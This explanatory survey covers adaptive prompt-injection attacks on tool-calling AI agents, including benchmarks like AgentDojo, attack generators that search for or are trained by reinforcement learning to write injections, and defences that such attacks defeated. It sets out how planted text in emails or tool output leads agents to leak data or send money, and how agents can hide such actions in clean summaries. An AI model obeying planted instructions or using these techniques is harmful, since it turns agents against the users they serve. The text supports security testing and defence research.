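# Adaptive attacks on AI agents that call tools, and what access to the tools adds to testing

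## What is an attack on an agent that calls tools?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can call tools, which are programs that send an email, read a file or execute code. People use agents to sort mail, book travel, pay bills and repair software. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers (incoming messages, web pages, comments in shared code), who can write it to mislead the agent into harming the person it works for. The tools can also have bugs that strangers may be able to reach. Developers and researchers test for both problems with attack generators, which are programs that write attacks and try them on an agent, usually using a language model. Many generators revise an attack after seeing how the agent responds. Some generators have access to the descriptions of the agent's tools, the tools' source code or records of the agent's tool calls.

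### The agent's loop

Imagine an agent that looks after the mailbox of a bookkeeper at a small firm. It has four tools: one searches the mailbox, one opens a message, one saves an attachment to a folder and one sends email. The bookkeeper asks it to save this week's supplier invoices and summarise what the firm owes.

The model starts from one long text, which contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the tool schemas (the name, description and input format of each tool), then the bookkeeper's request. The model produces a little reasoning and a tool call, in this case to the search tool with a keyword and a date range as inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the output, a list of messages, to the end of the text. The model reads the whole text again and chooses the next call. It opens a message, saves the attachment, opens another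 message, and eventually writes an answer without calling any tool, which ends the run. The tool trace is the ordered record of the calls, with their inputs and sometimes their outputs.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a paper on training agents to resist attacks, put the loop in compact form. At step *t* the model works from the context

H_t = (s, t_u, a_1 … a_(t−1), o_1 … o_(t−1))

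where s is the system prompt, t_u the user's task, each a an earlier action and each o an earlier tool output. An action consists of some text and a set of tool calls, and the run stops when that set is empty. The system prompt and the task come from people the agent is supposed to obey, but the outputs can come from anyone. An output that enters the context at step 3 is also still there at step 4 and at every step after that, so a single bad message can affect the rest of the run.

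The model cannot reliably keep these parts separate. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that the software turns the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Only special markers show where the user's request stops and a tool's output begins. Developers train models to give more weight to some parts than to others, but the architecture does not enforce this learned behavior.

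### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the agent and tries to override the developer's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. The attacker never talks to the agent and may not know who its user is. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

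Indirect injection calls for a different defence from jailbreaking, where users try to get a model to produce something its developer has prohibited. In a jailbreak the request is harmful, so the model can refuse it. The bookkeeper's request is harmless, but the planted instructions arrive inside messages the agent has to read to do the job. An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence protects the firm but leaves the invoices undone. The agent has to ignore the instructions and still use the invoice next to them. This is hard to train. He and colleagues note that if training gives only one score for a whole run, an agent can learn to abort or refuse whenever outside data look suspicious.

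### Two places where a weakness can lie

Suppose an attacker sends one of the supplier messages. It has a real-looking invoice attached, and its text includes an instruction for the agent to forward the firm's bank correspondence to an outside address. The bookkeeper's request is the user task, and the forwarding is the injection task. The attack succeeds if the model calls the send tool with the outside address. In that case every tool worked as its programmer intended, and the weakness was in the model's decision to follow the planted instructions. A developer might respond with more training, a filter on tool outputs, or a rule that a person must approve mail to new addresses.

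Now suppose the message contains no instructions, only an attachment with an unusual file name. The tool that saves attachments adds that name to the path of the invoice folder without checking it, and a name of the wrong form makes the tool save the file elsewhere on the computer, perhaps over an important file. The model did nothing wrong, since the bookkeeper wanted the invoices saved. The weakness is in the tool's code, so training the model to ignore instructions won't remove it, but a short check in the code would. This is a source-to-sink flaw, a path by which untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without adequate checks, and a tester can look for it by reading the code.

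The two can also combine, when planted text persuades the model to pass a tool an input that its code handles badly. The attacker may also control the tool itself. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists third-party tools and the memory an agent carries between sessions among the routes for an attack. In its example, a coding agent uses a security scanner on a server that an attacker controls. The scanner returns ordinary warnings until the user trusts it, then returns instructions to leak a secret. The scanner is malicious rather than buggy, and the attack still fails if the model ignores the instructions.

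### How researchers build a test

Most published tests examine the model's decision. The test that recurs throughout this literature is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of four simulated workplaces. One workplace has email, a calendar and cloud storage, another is a Slack messaging workspace, and the other two are a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state (such as the emails in the inbox or the money in the account) and tools that read or change it.

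The researchers wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. They then paired every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, and each pair is a scenario. The email and calendar workplace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gives 240 scenarios, and the four workplaces together give 629. Later versions have over 900, according to Hofer and colleagues.

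To run a scenario, the tester places the attack text in a slot in the simulated data, such as the body of an email, and starts the agent on the user task. The attack can only work if the agent reads it, so AgentDojo lists the tool calls that solve each user task and offers only slots in the outputs of those tools. AgentDojo shipped with a few static attacks, which are written in advance and not adjusted to the target's responses. Researchers can use an attack generator instead, which is why so many generators have been tested on this benchmark.

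When the run ends, one small program checks whether the agent completed the user task, and another, the success check for the attack, checks whether it carried out the injection task. Both can compare the state of the workplace before and after the run. The success check can be strict. One injection task in the travel agency asks the agent to book an expensive hotel and send an email with the user's personal data, and doing only one of these counts as a failed attack. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, often did one but never both.

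Debenedetti and colleagues worried that if another language model judged whether an attack had worked, an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well. A judge can also mistake an attempt for a success. Hofer and colleagues used a model to score attacks while they searched for better ones, and compared its verdicts with AgentDojo's programmed checks. The model missed no real successes, but of the attacks it called successful, only 52.3% had worked against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 29.4% against OpenAI's GPT-5. It saw only the agent's first response and scored the agent's apparent intent, but agents that set out to do something harmful quite often fail to finish it.

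*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena), a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Its 41 scenarios cover agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to bring about, but they did not know the full tool schemas. That is still more than most real attackers would know. Participants could also watch the agent's response and try again.

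In most scenarios an attack has to pass two checks. A program looks for the harmful tool call, and a language model scores whether the agent's final answer hides what happened. The second check matters because few users read the tool trace, and a clean-looking summary will satisfy most of them. A harmful action that the answer reveals doesn't count as a success, so there are fewer successes than harmful actions.

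Neither test reveals much about bugs in real tools. AgentDojo's tools are functions that the researchers wrote for simulated data. IPI Arena's tool-calling scenarios often have no working tool, because a language model invents the output or the organisers supply it in advance. A developer whose agent did perfectly on both tests would still not know whether the code that saves the bookkeeper's attachments has bugs.

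### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which is easy to misread because people divide by different things. ASR per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeeded. ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, which depends on how many attempts each scenario got. ASR@k is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded at least once within k attempts, so the number of attempts is explicit. For a fixed set of attacks drawn from Gray Swan's competitions, Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen.

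The per-attempt and per-scenario figures can look as if they come from different systems. The Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 results in the table come from a test that used Shade against coding agents. Shade is an attack generator made by Gray Swan, the company behind IPI Arena. Both models had extended reasoning switched on and ran without Anthropic's extra detectors for injected text.

| Target | Test | ASR per attempt | Scenarios broken at least once | Attempts allowed |
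|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | IPI Arena (Dziemian and colleagues) | 0.5% | 13 of 37 | about 12,000 in total |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IPI Arena (Dziemian and colleagues) | 8.5% | 37 of 37 | about 19,600 in total |
| GPT-5 | AgentDojo (Hofer and colleagues) | 4.7% | 30% of 80 | 4 full searches |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding (Anthropic) | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 200 per scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade, coding (Anthropic) | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 200 per scenario |

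Attempts on Opus 5 succeeded less than a third as often as attempts on Fable 5.1, but only four fewer scenarios broke. We can't calculate the scenario figure from the attempt figure. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, the probability of breaking a given scenario within 200 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0926)^200, or practically 1, yet nine of the 40 scenarios held. The successes must be concentrated in the scenarios that are easy to break. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that two versions of one attack method had nearly equal ASR against GPT-5, 4.5% and 4.7%, but the first broke about 14% of the scenarios and the second 30%.

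The meaning of "attempt" also varies between studies. In the Shade test, an attempt is a single try at a scenario. For Hofer and colleagues, it is a whole search, in which the generator may write and discard many candidates before choosing one, so four of their attempts involve a very different amount of work from four Shade attempts. In IPI Arena, participants chose which of their attempts to submit for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the submitted ones, and the published ASR is based on all attempts.

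Even with the denominator settled, an agent can have a low ASR without resisting attacks, for example because it never read the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that ASR on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 60% when the injection came at the first turn to 0% at the fifth. The study separates runs in which the agent read the injection and ignored it from runs that ended before the agent reached it, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

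An attack may also fail because the agent is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. In the original AgentDojo results, Cohere's Command R+ had an ASR of about 1%, against 48% for GPT-4o. But Command R+ completed only 25% of the user tasks when nobody was attacking it, while GPT-4o completed 69%. This is one reason testers also measure how often the agent completes the user's task, both without an attack (benign utility) and during one (utility under attack). The other reason is that a defence can lower ASR by blocking the user's task along with the attacker's. When Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o a detector that aborts the run as soon as it flags a tool output, ASR dropped to 8%, but the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent still completed the user's task also dropped, from 50% to 21%.

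## How does an attack generator change its prompts in response to the target?

In the original AgentDojo experiments, a detector lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 8%, but it was tested only on static attacks, so nobody reworded the injected text after the detector aborted a run. An attacker who could try again would reword the text, and attack generators automate that rewording.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

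Researchers call such attacks adaptive, but they use the word for two different things. An iterative-adaptive attack changes after each response from the target. A defence-adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in use. An attack can be either without being the other.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm installs a filter that deletes anything resembling a command from incoming mail. An attacker who has never heard of the filter sends a message, sees that nothing happens, and keeps rewording it until something works. Her attack is iterative-adaptive only. Another attacker reads the filter's documentation, works out what kind of text it lets through, and sends a single message. Because he didn't need to see a response, his attack is defence-adaptive only.

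*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests the defence MELON against attack generators with and without information about how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably didn't come from the user's request, so MELON treats it as the result of an injection. A generator given no information about MELON, which refined its prompts over repeated attempts, succeeded in 76% of scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful call only in the first run. When the researchers gave the generator full information about MELON, it succeeded in 95%.

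Papers disagree about what makes an attack adaptive. Nasr and colleagues do not count running an off-the-shelf search as an adaptive evaluation if the search isn't tailored to the defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, use the word for a generator that has information from published work about the kinds of defence that exist, but not about which one it faces. They also list TopicAttack among the adaptive attacks, though they mention that it uses no feedback from the agent and that they had to add a feedback loop for their comparison. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, require an adaptive attacker to know the defence and the user's task, and also to observe the agent's inputs and outputs. A claim that a defence "resists adaptive attacks" therefore tells readers little unless they know what information the attacker had and what it could observe.

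### The search loop

Most generators repeat four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. Suppose a generator is looking for an email that makes the bookkeeper's agent forward the firm's bank correspondence. A language model (the attacker model) proposes one or more candidates after reading the injection task and some earlier attempts. The generator scores each candidate by placing it in the simulated mailbox, running the agent, and turning the outcome into feedback. This can be slow and expensive, because one score may take a whole run with many tool calls. The generator then selects which candidates to build on and updates what the next proposal starts from, for instance by adding the latest results to the attacker model's prompt.

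Very different methods fit this description. In a gradient-based attack, the generator uses the target model's weights to calculate which tokens to swap. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's own weights. Search-based attacks change only the candidates and the prompts, not any weights. A human attacker goes through the same steps by hand.

### What the generator learns from a failed attempt

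The least feedback an attack generator can receive is a success bit, which records only whether the attack worked. This gives it little to work with when nearly every attack fails. For example, one email might have no effect on the agent, while another gets it to propose forwarding the correspondence and ask the bookkeeper for confirmation. Both score zero, though a person would see that the second is the one to build on. Nasr and colleagues argue that a success bit alone makes the search close to random guessing. They gave their attacker model the text of the agent's output and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model.

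An older result seems to conflict with this. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) describes TAP, a generator that searches for jailbreaks of chat models. TAP's success rate was 84% with a judge that scored responses from 1 to 10 and 86% with a yes-or-no judge, a difference of one request in a test set of 50. But TAP's attacker model also reads the target's reply and can infer from a refusal how far it got, so the numerical score may add little. The two findings are compatible if the attacker learns mostly from the text of the reply.

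When the target is an agent, the attack generator can use the agent's tool calls as well as its replies. Hofer and colleagues, who adapted TAP to AgentDojo, showed the attacker model the score, the agent's full response and any triggered tool calls. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving an attacker model the whole record of earlier runs and having it reason in four parts: what the test case is for, why the earlier attempts failed, which strategies to use now, and how to apply them. The attacker model has to keep the original harmful goal, so that it can't improve its score by switching to an easier one.

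Reasoning by the attacker model does seem to help. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write the attacks, switching on its reasoning raised the attack success rate from 23.3% to 36.8% against OpenAI's o4-mini, and from 20.7% to 25.9% against GPT-5-mini. Because the comparison covers all kinds of reasoning, it doesn't show how much diagnosing failures contributed.

More feedback can also make a generator worse. AutoDojo normally gives its attacker model only a count of successes, from which the model must infer why some candidates did better and what sort of defence is active. In a test with GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool outputs, Ma and colleagues also gave the attacker model the classifier's scores and told it whether the filter had caught each failed injection or the agent had ignored it. The attack success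 rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They attribute this to the attacker model concentrating on getting past the filter, which produced text that no longer persuaded the agent to act.

Nasr and colleagues also fed detector scores to their generator, and reached a 71% attack success rate against PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. Their search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, whereas AutoDojo wrote six new candidates for each injection task. A longer search might overcome the trade-off that hurt AutoDojo, but neither paper tests this.

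### What the generator keeps

Generators differ most in what they keep from one attempt to the next. Much of the later work builds on two designs from 2023, PAIR and TAP, whose structures are still in use. Their reported success rates are out of date because they were measured on chat models that are no longer considered strong.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model revises its prompt using a conversation that records its earlier attempts. The attacker writes each prompt with a short note on how it should improve on the last one. PAIR adds the prompt, the target's reply and a judge's score to the conversation, and the attacker continues from there. The target sees only the current prompt. Several conversations, or streams, can run in parallel without sharing anything, so a tester with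 a fixed number of queries has to choose between many short streams and a few long ones. Chao and colleagues found that many short streams worked well and settled on 30 streams of at most three attempts each, which allows only two rewrites per stream.

TAP keeps a tree of conversations. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every surviving prompt. An evaluator model deletes the variations that have drifted from the original request, and the rest go to the target. The ten best-scoring prompts survive into the next round, each with its own history. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no deletions.

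Mehrotra and colleagues ran an ablation with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests, with 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times and counted a request as a success if any search succeeded. Without the deletion of off-topic prompts, success was 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55.4, probably because off-topic prompts took up some of the ten places. Hofer and colleagues dropped the off-topic check when they adapted the method to agents, because they found it ineffective for prompt injection.

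In a genetic search, the generator keeps a population of candidate prompts. Nasr and colleagues sorted past candidates into a grid by length and by how unusual they were, and kept the best one in each cell. A long, unusual injection can then survive even if a short, conventional one scores higher. At each step, the generator drew some top candidates and some random ones, gave them to the attacker model with their scores and feedback, and requested eight new ones. The attacker model therefore works from a sample of what has worked and failed instead of the history of one line of attack. The grid did better than a simpler version with a single pool in a few settings, but the researchers doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

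AgentVigil, an attack generator from 2025, borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many mutated inputs. According to Ma and colleagues, it mutates injection templates and uses Monte Carlo tree search to guide the process. The search tracks how well each branch of a tree has done. It tries both successful branches and ones it has hardly explored, in case an early failure was bad luck.

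PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each new scenario. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) think this is the main reason search methods had performed worse than trained attackers, which store what they learn in their weights. Their system, PIMiner, gives a search three kinds of memory. Like PAIR, it keeps the history of the current scenario. It also keeps a summary of what has worked in earlier scenarios with the same target, and a library of strategies that persists across targets and benchmarks. Each library entry is a text file containing a strategy, the models and tasks it suits, examples, and the conditions under which it fails.

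A router model picks the three most relevant files from the library for each scenario. This keeps the attacker model's prompt short, since the generator processes the whole prompt again at each attempt. After a batch of scenarios, another model reads the results and edits the library. It may add a new strategy or widen the stated scope of an old one after a success, and it narrows the scope after repeated failures.

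The ablation suggests that both longer-lasting memories help. Compared with an attacker that remembered only the current scenario, they raised average ASR@10 on IPI Arena by 19.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker model and by 17.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, across four target models from outside the training set. The library also works without the rest of the system. When Wang and colleagues added it to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash attacking GPT-4o-mini, ASR rose from 14% to 52%, which is a large change even though there were only 21 test scenarios.

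PIMiner's direct comparison with older methods is harder to interpret. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark than AgentDojo, PIMiner succeeded in every scenario against GPT-5-nano, while TAP succeeded in 8% and PAIR in 1%. Memory alone may not explain the gap, because the TAP and PAIR figures come from an earlier paper and PIMiner used Claude Opus 4.7 to write its attacks.

SIRAJ starts its search from a varied set of test cases generated for the particular agent, then draws on a fixed list of attack strategies. To generate the cases, a model lists specific harmful outcomes that the agent's tools make possible, such as leaking a password. It then writes several cases for each outcome, varying the sequence of tool calls or whether the attack comes from a malicious user or planted content. Zhou and colleagues report about 2.5 times as many kinds of harmful outcome as their baselines produced,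 and about twice the variety of tool-call sequences. Starting from many test cases won't make any one attack stronger, but it helps a tester find problems that a search from a single case would miss.

| Generator | What it keeps between attempts | What it learns from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (Chao and colleagues) | One conversation per stream | The target's reply and a score |
| TAP (Mehrotra and colleagues) | Up to ten prompts, each with its conversation | The target's reply and a score |
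| Genetic search (Nasr and colleagues) | A varied pool of candidates | The agent's output and a critic's score |
| AgentVigil (as described by Ma and colleagues) | Injection templates in a search tree | The agent's observed behaviour |
| AutoDojo (Ma and colleagues) | A ranked list of candidates | The number of user tasks on which the candidate worked |
| SIRAJ (Zhou and colleagues) | Records of earlier runs of the same test case | The agent's actions, including tool calls |
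| PIMiner (Wang and colleagues), when testing | The scenario's history, a summary of other scenarios, and a strategy library | The agent's final output and a success bit |

### One injection, many user tasks

A generator that tunes an injection to one user task assumes that the attacker knows what the user will ask. Somebody who plants text in a hotel review does not know this. One guest's agent may read the review to compare prices, another's to book a room. Ma and colleagues therefore score each candidate x over the whole set C of user tasks in which the agent reads the same piece of planted content:

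S_C(x) = Σ_(c ∈ C) 1[the agent performs the injection task in case c, given x]

The term in brackets is 1 if the attack works in that case and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is the number of cases in which the attack works. Real attackers could often get this count. For example, an attacker trying to redirect payments can count the payments that arrive without knowing how many attempts failed.

The number of user tasks a candidate works for is also more informative than a single result. One success may be luck, but a candidate that works for seven tasks is almost certainly better than one that works for two. Counting successes gives the generator a graded score without a judge model, which could score candidates wrongly. AutoDojo ranks its candidates by this score, shows the top five to the attacker model, and writes six new ones before returning the best of them.

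With such a small budget, the results are mixed. Against GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, ASR rose from 0.0% with AgentDojo's static attack to 28.0%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, it reached only 4.6%. Defences that restrict what the agent may do held up better than filters. With GPT-4o-mini, ASR rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which checks each action against a plan that a model makes from the user's request. These figures come from one final injection for each attacker goal, so the increases aren't simply due to the generator having many tries at each user task.

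The injections that got past PIGuard differed from the static ones. In the case that Ma and colleagues examine most closely, the successful text contained no sentence that read as a command and looked like part of the document that the user had asked the agent to process. This approach worked best when the user asked the agent to do whatever the content said, as in a request to complete everything on a list. ASR was 54.2% for such tasks and 17.3% for tasks that the user had fully specified. However, only four of the 57 user tasks were of the first type.

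Hofer and colleagues saw a similar change as the target got stronger. Text that claimed authority over the agent often worked on the first try against Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 tended to ignore such text, and the injections that succeeded against it fitted in with the user's task.

Scoring an injection over many tasks can make it less effective, since it can't be tailored to any one of them. When Ma and colleagues instead gave the generator a separate result for each user task, ASR on AgentDojo's travel scenarios rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. But when Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5, the many-task version of their attack succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the single-task version. They suspect that optimising over several tasks at once helps the search move past solutions that work for only one. However, the many-task attack on GPT-5 never succeeded in the travel agency scenarios, which they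 had left out of the optimisation.

The many-task search also needs a capable attacker model. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-4B from 45.2% to 10.7%. In the single-task version, the same change cut the rate only from 44.6% to 36.6%.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, is the best-known evidence that static tests overstate how well a defence works. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using four kinds of method. Eight of the defences protect tool-calling agents in AgentDojo, and the researchers tested these with genetic search and human attackers. They used reinforcement learning against the other four, which include defences against jailbreaks, and also tried a gradient-based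 attack on one of those four. Attack success rates passed 90% against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

Three of the defences rely only on the prompt. Nasr and colleagues tested two of them in AgentDojo. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. They report that static attacks had an ASR as low as 1% against these two defences and that their search raised it above 95%. The full results are less uniform. Each cell of this table gives the ASR under AgentDojo's static attack, followed by the ASR under the search.

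| Agent's model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% figure is for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers trained to resist injections. The static attack succeeded only 5% of the time against it with no other defence, so the low figure is due more to the model's training than to Spotlighting. Against Gemini, the static attack worked more than a quarter of the time even with Spotlighting. The search never came near 95% against GPT-5 Mini. It succeeded in 75% of scenarios without Spotlighting and 47% with it, so the defence may have helped. The paper concludes that prompt-based defences offer no more robustness than the undefended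 model. That fits the results for three of the four models but is harder to reconcile with those for GPT-5 Mini.

As a group, the human attackers did better than the search. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with one run of a program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. People were more efficient, though, and they broke scenarios on which the search used up its whole budget, which is one reason to keep them involved in testing.

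Nasr and colleagues don't try to limit the attacker's resources, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all rather than how hard it is to break. Their search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and counted a scenario as broken once any candidate worked, whereas the static attack was a single template. Part of every jump in the table may therefore come from the number of tries and would appear even if the generator learned nothing from its failures. That part probably isn't large for Gemini, since the median number of queries before the first success, among the scenarios that broke, was 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. But the experiment didn't include a generator that made equally many attempts without feedback, so it can't measure what the feedback contributed.

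The figures can't be used to rank the defences either. The researchers followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks, goals and attack methods differ, and they warn against comparing the numbers. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before reading any untrusted content. In most of the chosen scenarios, an injection could not have changed that plan, so the attack would have failed however the generator worded it.

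A later defence, AttriGuard, has done better under the same type of attack. It reruns the agent with tool outputs altered to weaken any instructions in them, and blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes. He and colleagues adapted the attack framework from *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave the attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard, and measured an attack success rate of 6.6% with Gemini 2.5. Under the same test, the rates for other defences that had looked strong against static attacks ranged from 29.5% to 82.0%. This is encouraging, but He and colleagues were testing their own defence, and a search badly suited to its target also produces a low rate. They say that AttriGuard has no proof of robustness and that an optimised attack could in theory get through.

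### Where the search goes wrong

A judge model often decides which candidate prompts survive and when the search stops, so its errors can misdirect the search or end it too early. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, even though the target was no safer. The weaker judge often labeled failed attacks as successes, which stopped the search after about four queries on average.

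A stricter judge misses more of the attacks that worked. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but called 16% of the harmless responses jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, mislabeled only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard because they preferred to underreport the success rate. That makes sense for published results, but a generator that searches with such a judge will often keep looking after it has found a working attack.

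A generator can also learn to exploit its own scoring rule. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues scored an attacker on how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to echo repeated text, but the higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a flaw in the scoring.

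Even a perfect judge will give the same injection different scores, because the agent behaves differently from run to run. Suppose an injection succeeds in 10% of runs. A generator that tries it once will discard it nine times out of ten, and six tries will all fail with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. A search can also overrate a weak injection. One that works only 1% of the time is nearly useless, but a search that makes 800 attempts at that rate will almost certainly record at least one success. To deal with this, Hofer and colleagues averaged scores over repeated trials during the search, then ran each finished injection six more times. They also ran four independent searches for every scenario. Nasr and colleagues ran the genetic search in *The Attacker Moves Second* once per scenario, and they say that results varied a great deal between runs.

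An attacker model that reads its best attempt so far usually produces a variation on it, and the variations soon stop helping. Nasr and colleagues found that their search mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they noticed no strategy completely new to the literature. In AutoDojo, doubling the budget from six new candidates to twelve raised the attack success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%, with most of the gain in the travel scenarios. Ma and colleagues had already built in a rule that makes the attacker model change strategy when recent attempts stop improving.

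Starting a new search may be a better use of the budget than continuing the current one. Hofer and colleagues suggest this because their four independent searches together broke many more scenarios than one would expect from the average success rate. PAIR keeps its streams short for a similar reason. A strategy library makes it harder to start again, since its purpose is to send the generator back to what worked before. Wang and colleagues let the router choose a blank template when no stored strategy seems to fit, so the attacker model can begin from scratch.

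The attacker model sometimes refuses to write attacks. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the final outputs were empty or contained a refusal. In a few cases, the model wrote a correctly formatted injection that warned the agent that the injection was malicious. Changes to the instructions and the scoring reduced the share of empty outputs and refusals to about 23%. A tester who looked only at the attack success rate could easily have mistaken the effect of the attacker model's own safety training for resistance in the target agent.

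## What does training an attacker by reinforcement learning add?

PAIR and TAP discard what they found when they move on to a new scenario, and PIMiner saves some of it in text files. Reinforcement learning (RL) stores it in the weights of the attacker model. The model writes thousands of injections against one or more targets, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write text like the successful injections. The trained attacker can then write an injection for a new scenario without a search.

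### When training is worth the cost

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs most of its queries up front, during training. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, a recipe for training a small Llama model to write injections. The model makes 40 passes through 310 attacker goals from InjecAgent and writes eight injections per goal on each pass, for a total of 99,200. The genetic search in *The Attacker Moves Second* could use up to 800 queries per scenario, and at that limit 99,200 queries would cover 124 scenarios. The comparison is rough because InjecAgent tests a single decision, while a run in AgentDojo can take many tool calls. Still, search is probably the better choice for someone with 30 scenarios to test. *Heads of Security*, a 2026 paper on a defence, trains attackers on the same schedule against newer models,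 including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Training an attacker is more useful to a developer who wants thousands of injections to train an agent to resist them. He and colleagues consider search impractical for this because it can take hundreds of runs per task. A developer can also keep every successful injection the attacker writes during its own training, whereas researchers who only want to evaluate a target usually discard these and test the finished attacker.

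RL doesn't always produce a reusable attacker. AutoInject, from Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's *Learning to Inject* (2026), can train on the same task it is attacking, which makes it closer to a search that updates weights. But Chen and colleagues report that many of its injections also work on other models and tasks.

### Learning from a success bit

Suppose the attacker model writes eight emails, each meant to make the bookkeeper's agent forward the firm's bank correspondence. The reward r is 1 if the agent completes the injection task and 0 if it doesn't. RL-Hammer and PISmith, another RL method, both use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each email with the others in its group:

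A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

A is the advantage. If two of the eight emails work, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful email has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failed one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes text like the successful emails more likely and text like the failed ones less likely. If only one email works, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

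If all eight emails in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens most of the time against a well-defended agent. If each email has a 1% chance of working, all eight fail with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. Wen and colleagues found that plain GRPO reached an attack success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models with built-in defences, even after long training.

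RL-Hammer gets around this by training against an easy target and a hard one together. An injection that works on both earns the full reward, and one that works on only one earns part of it, so the attacker can start learning before it beats the hard target. An attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded every time against that model but never against GPT-4o. When Wen and colleagues added GPT-4o as a second training target, the success rate against it rose to 98%.

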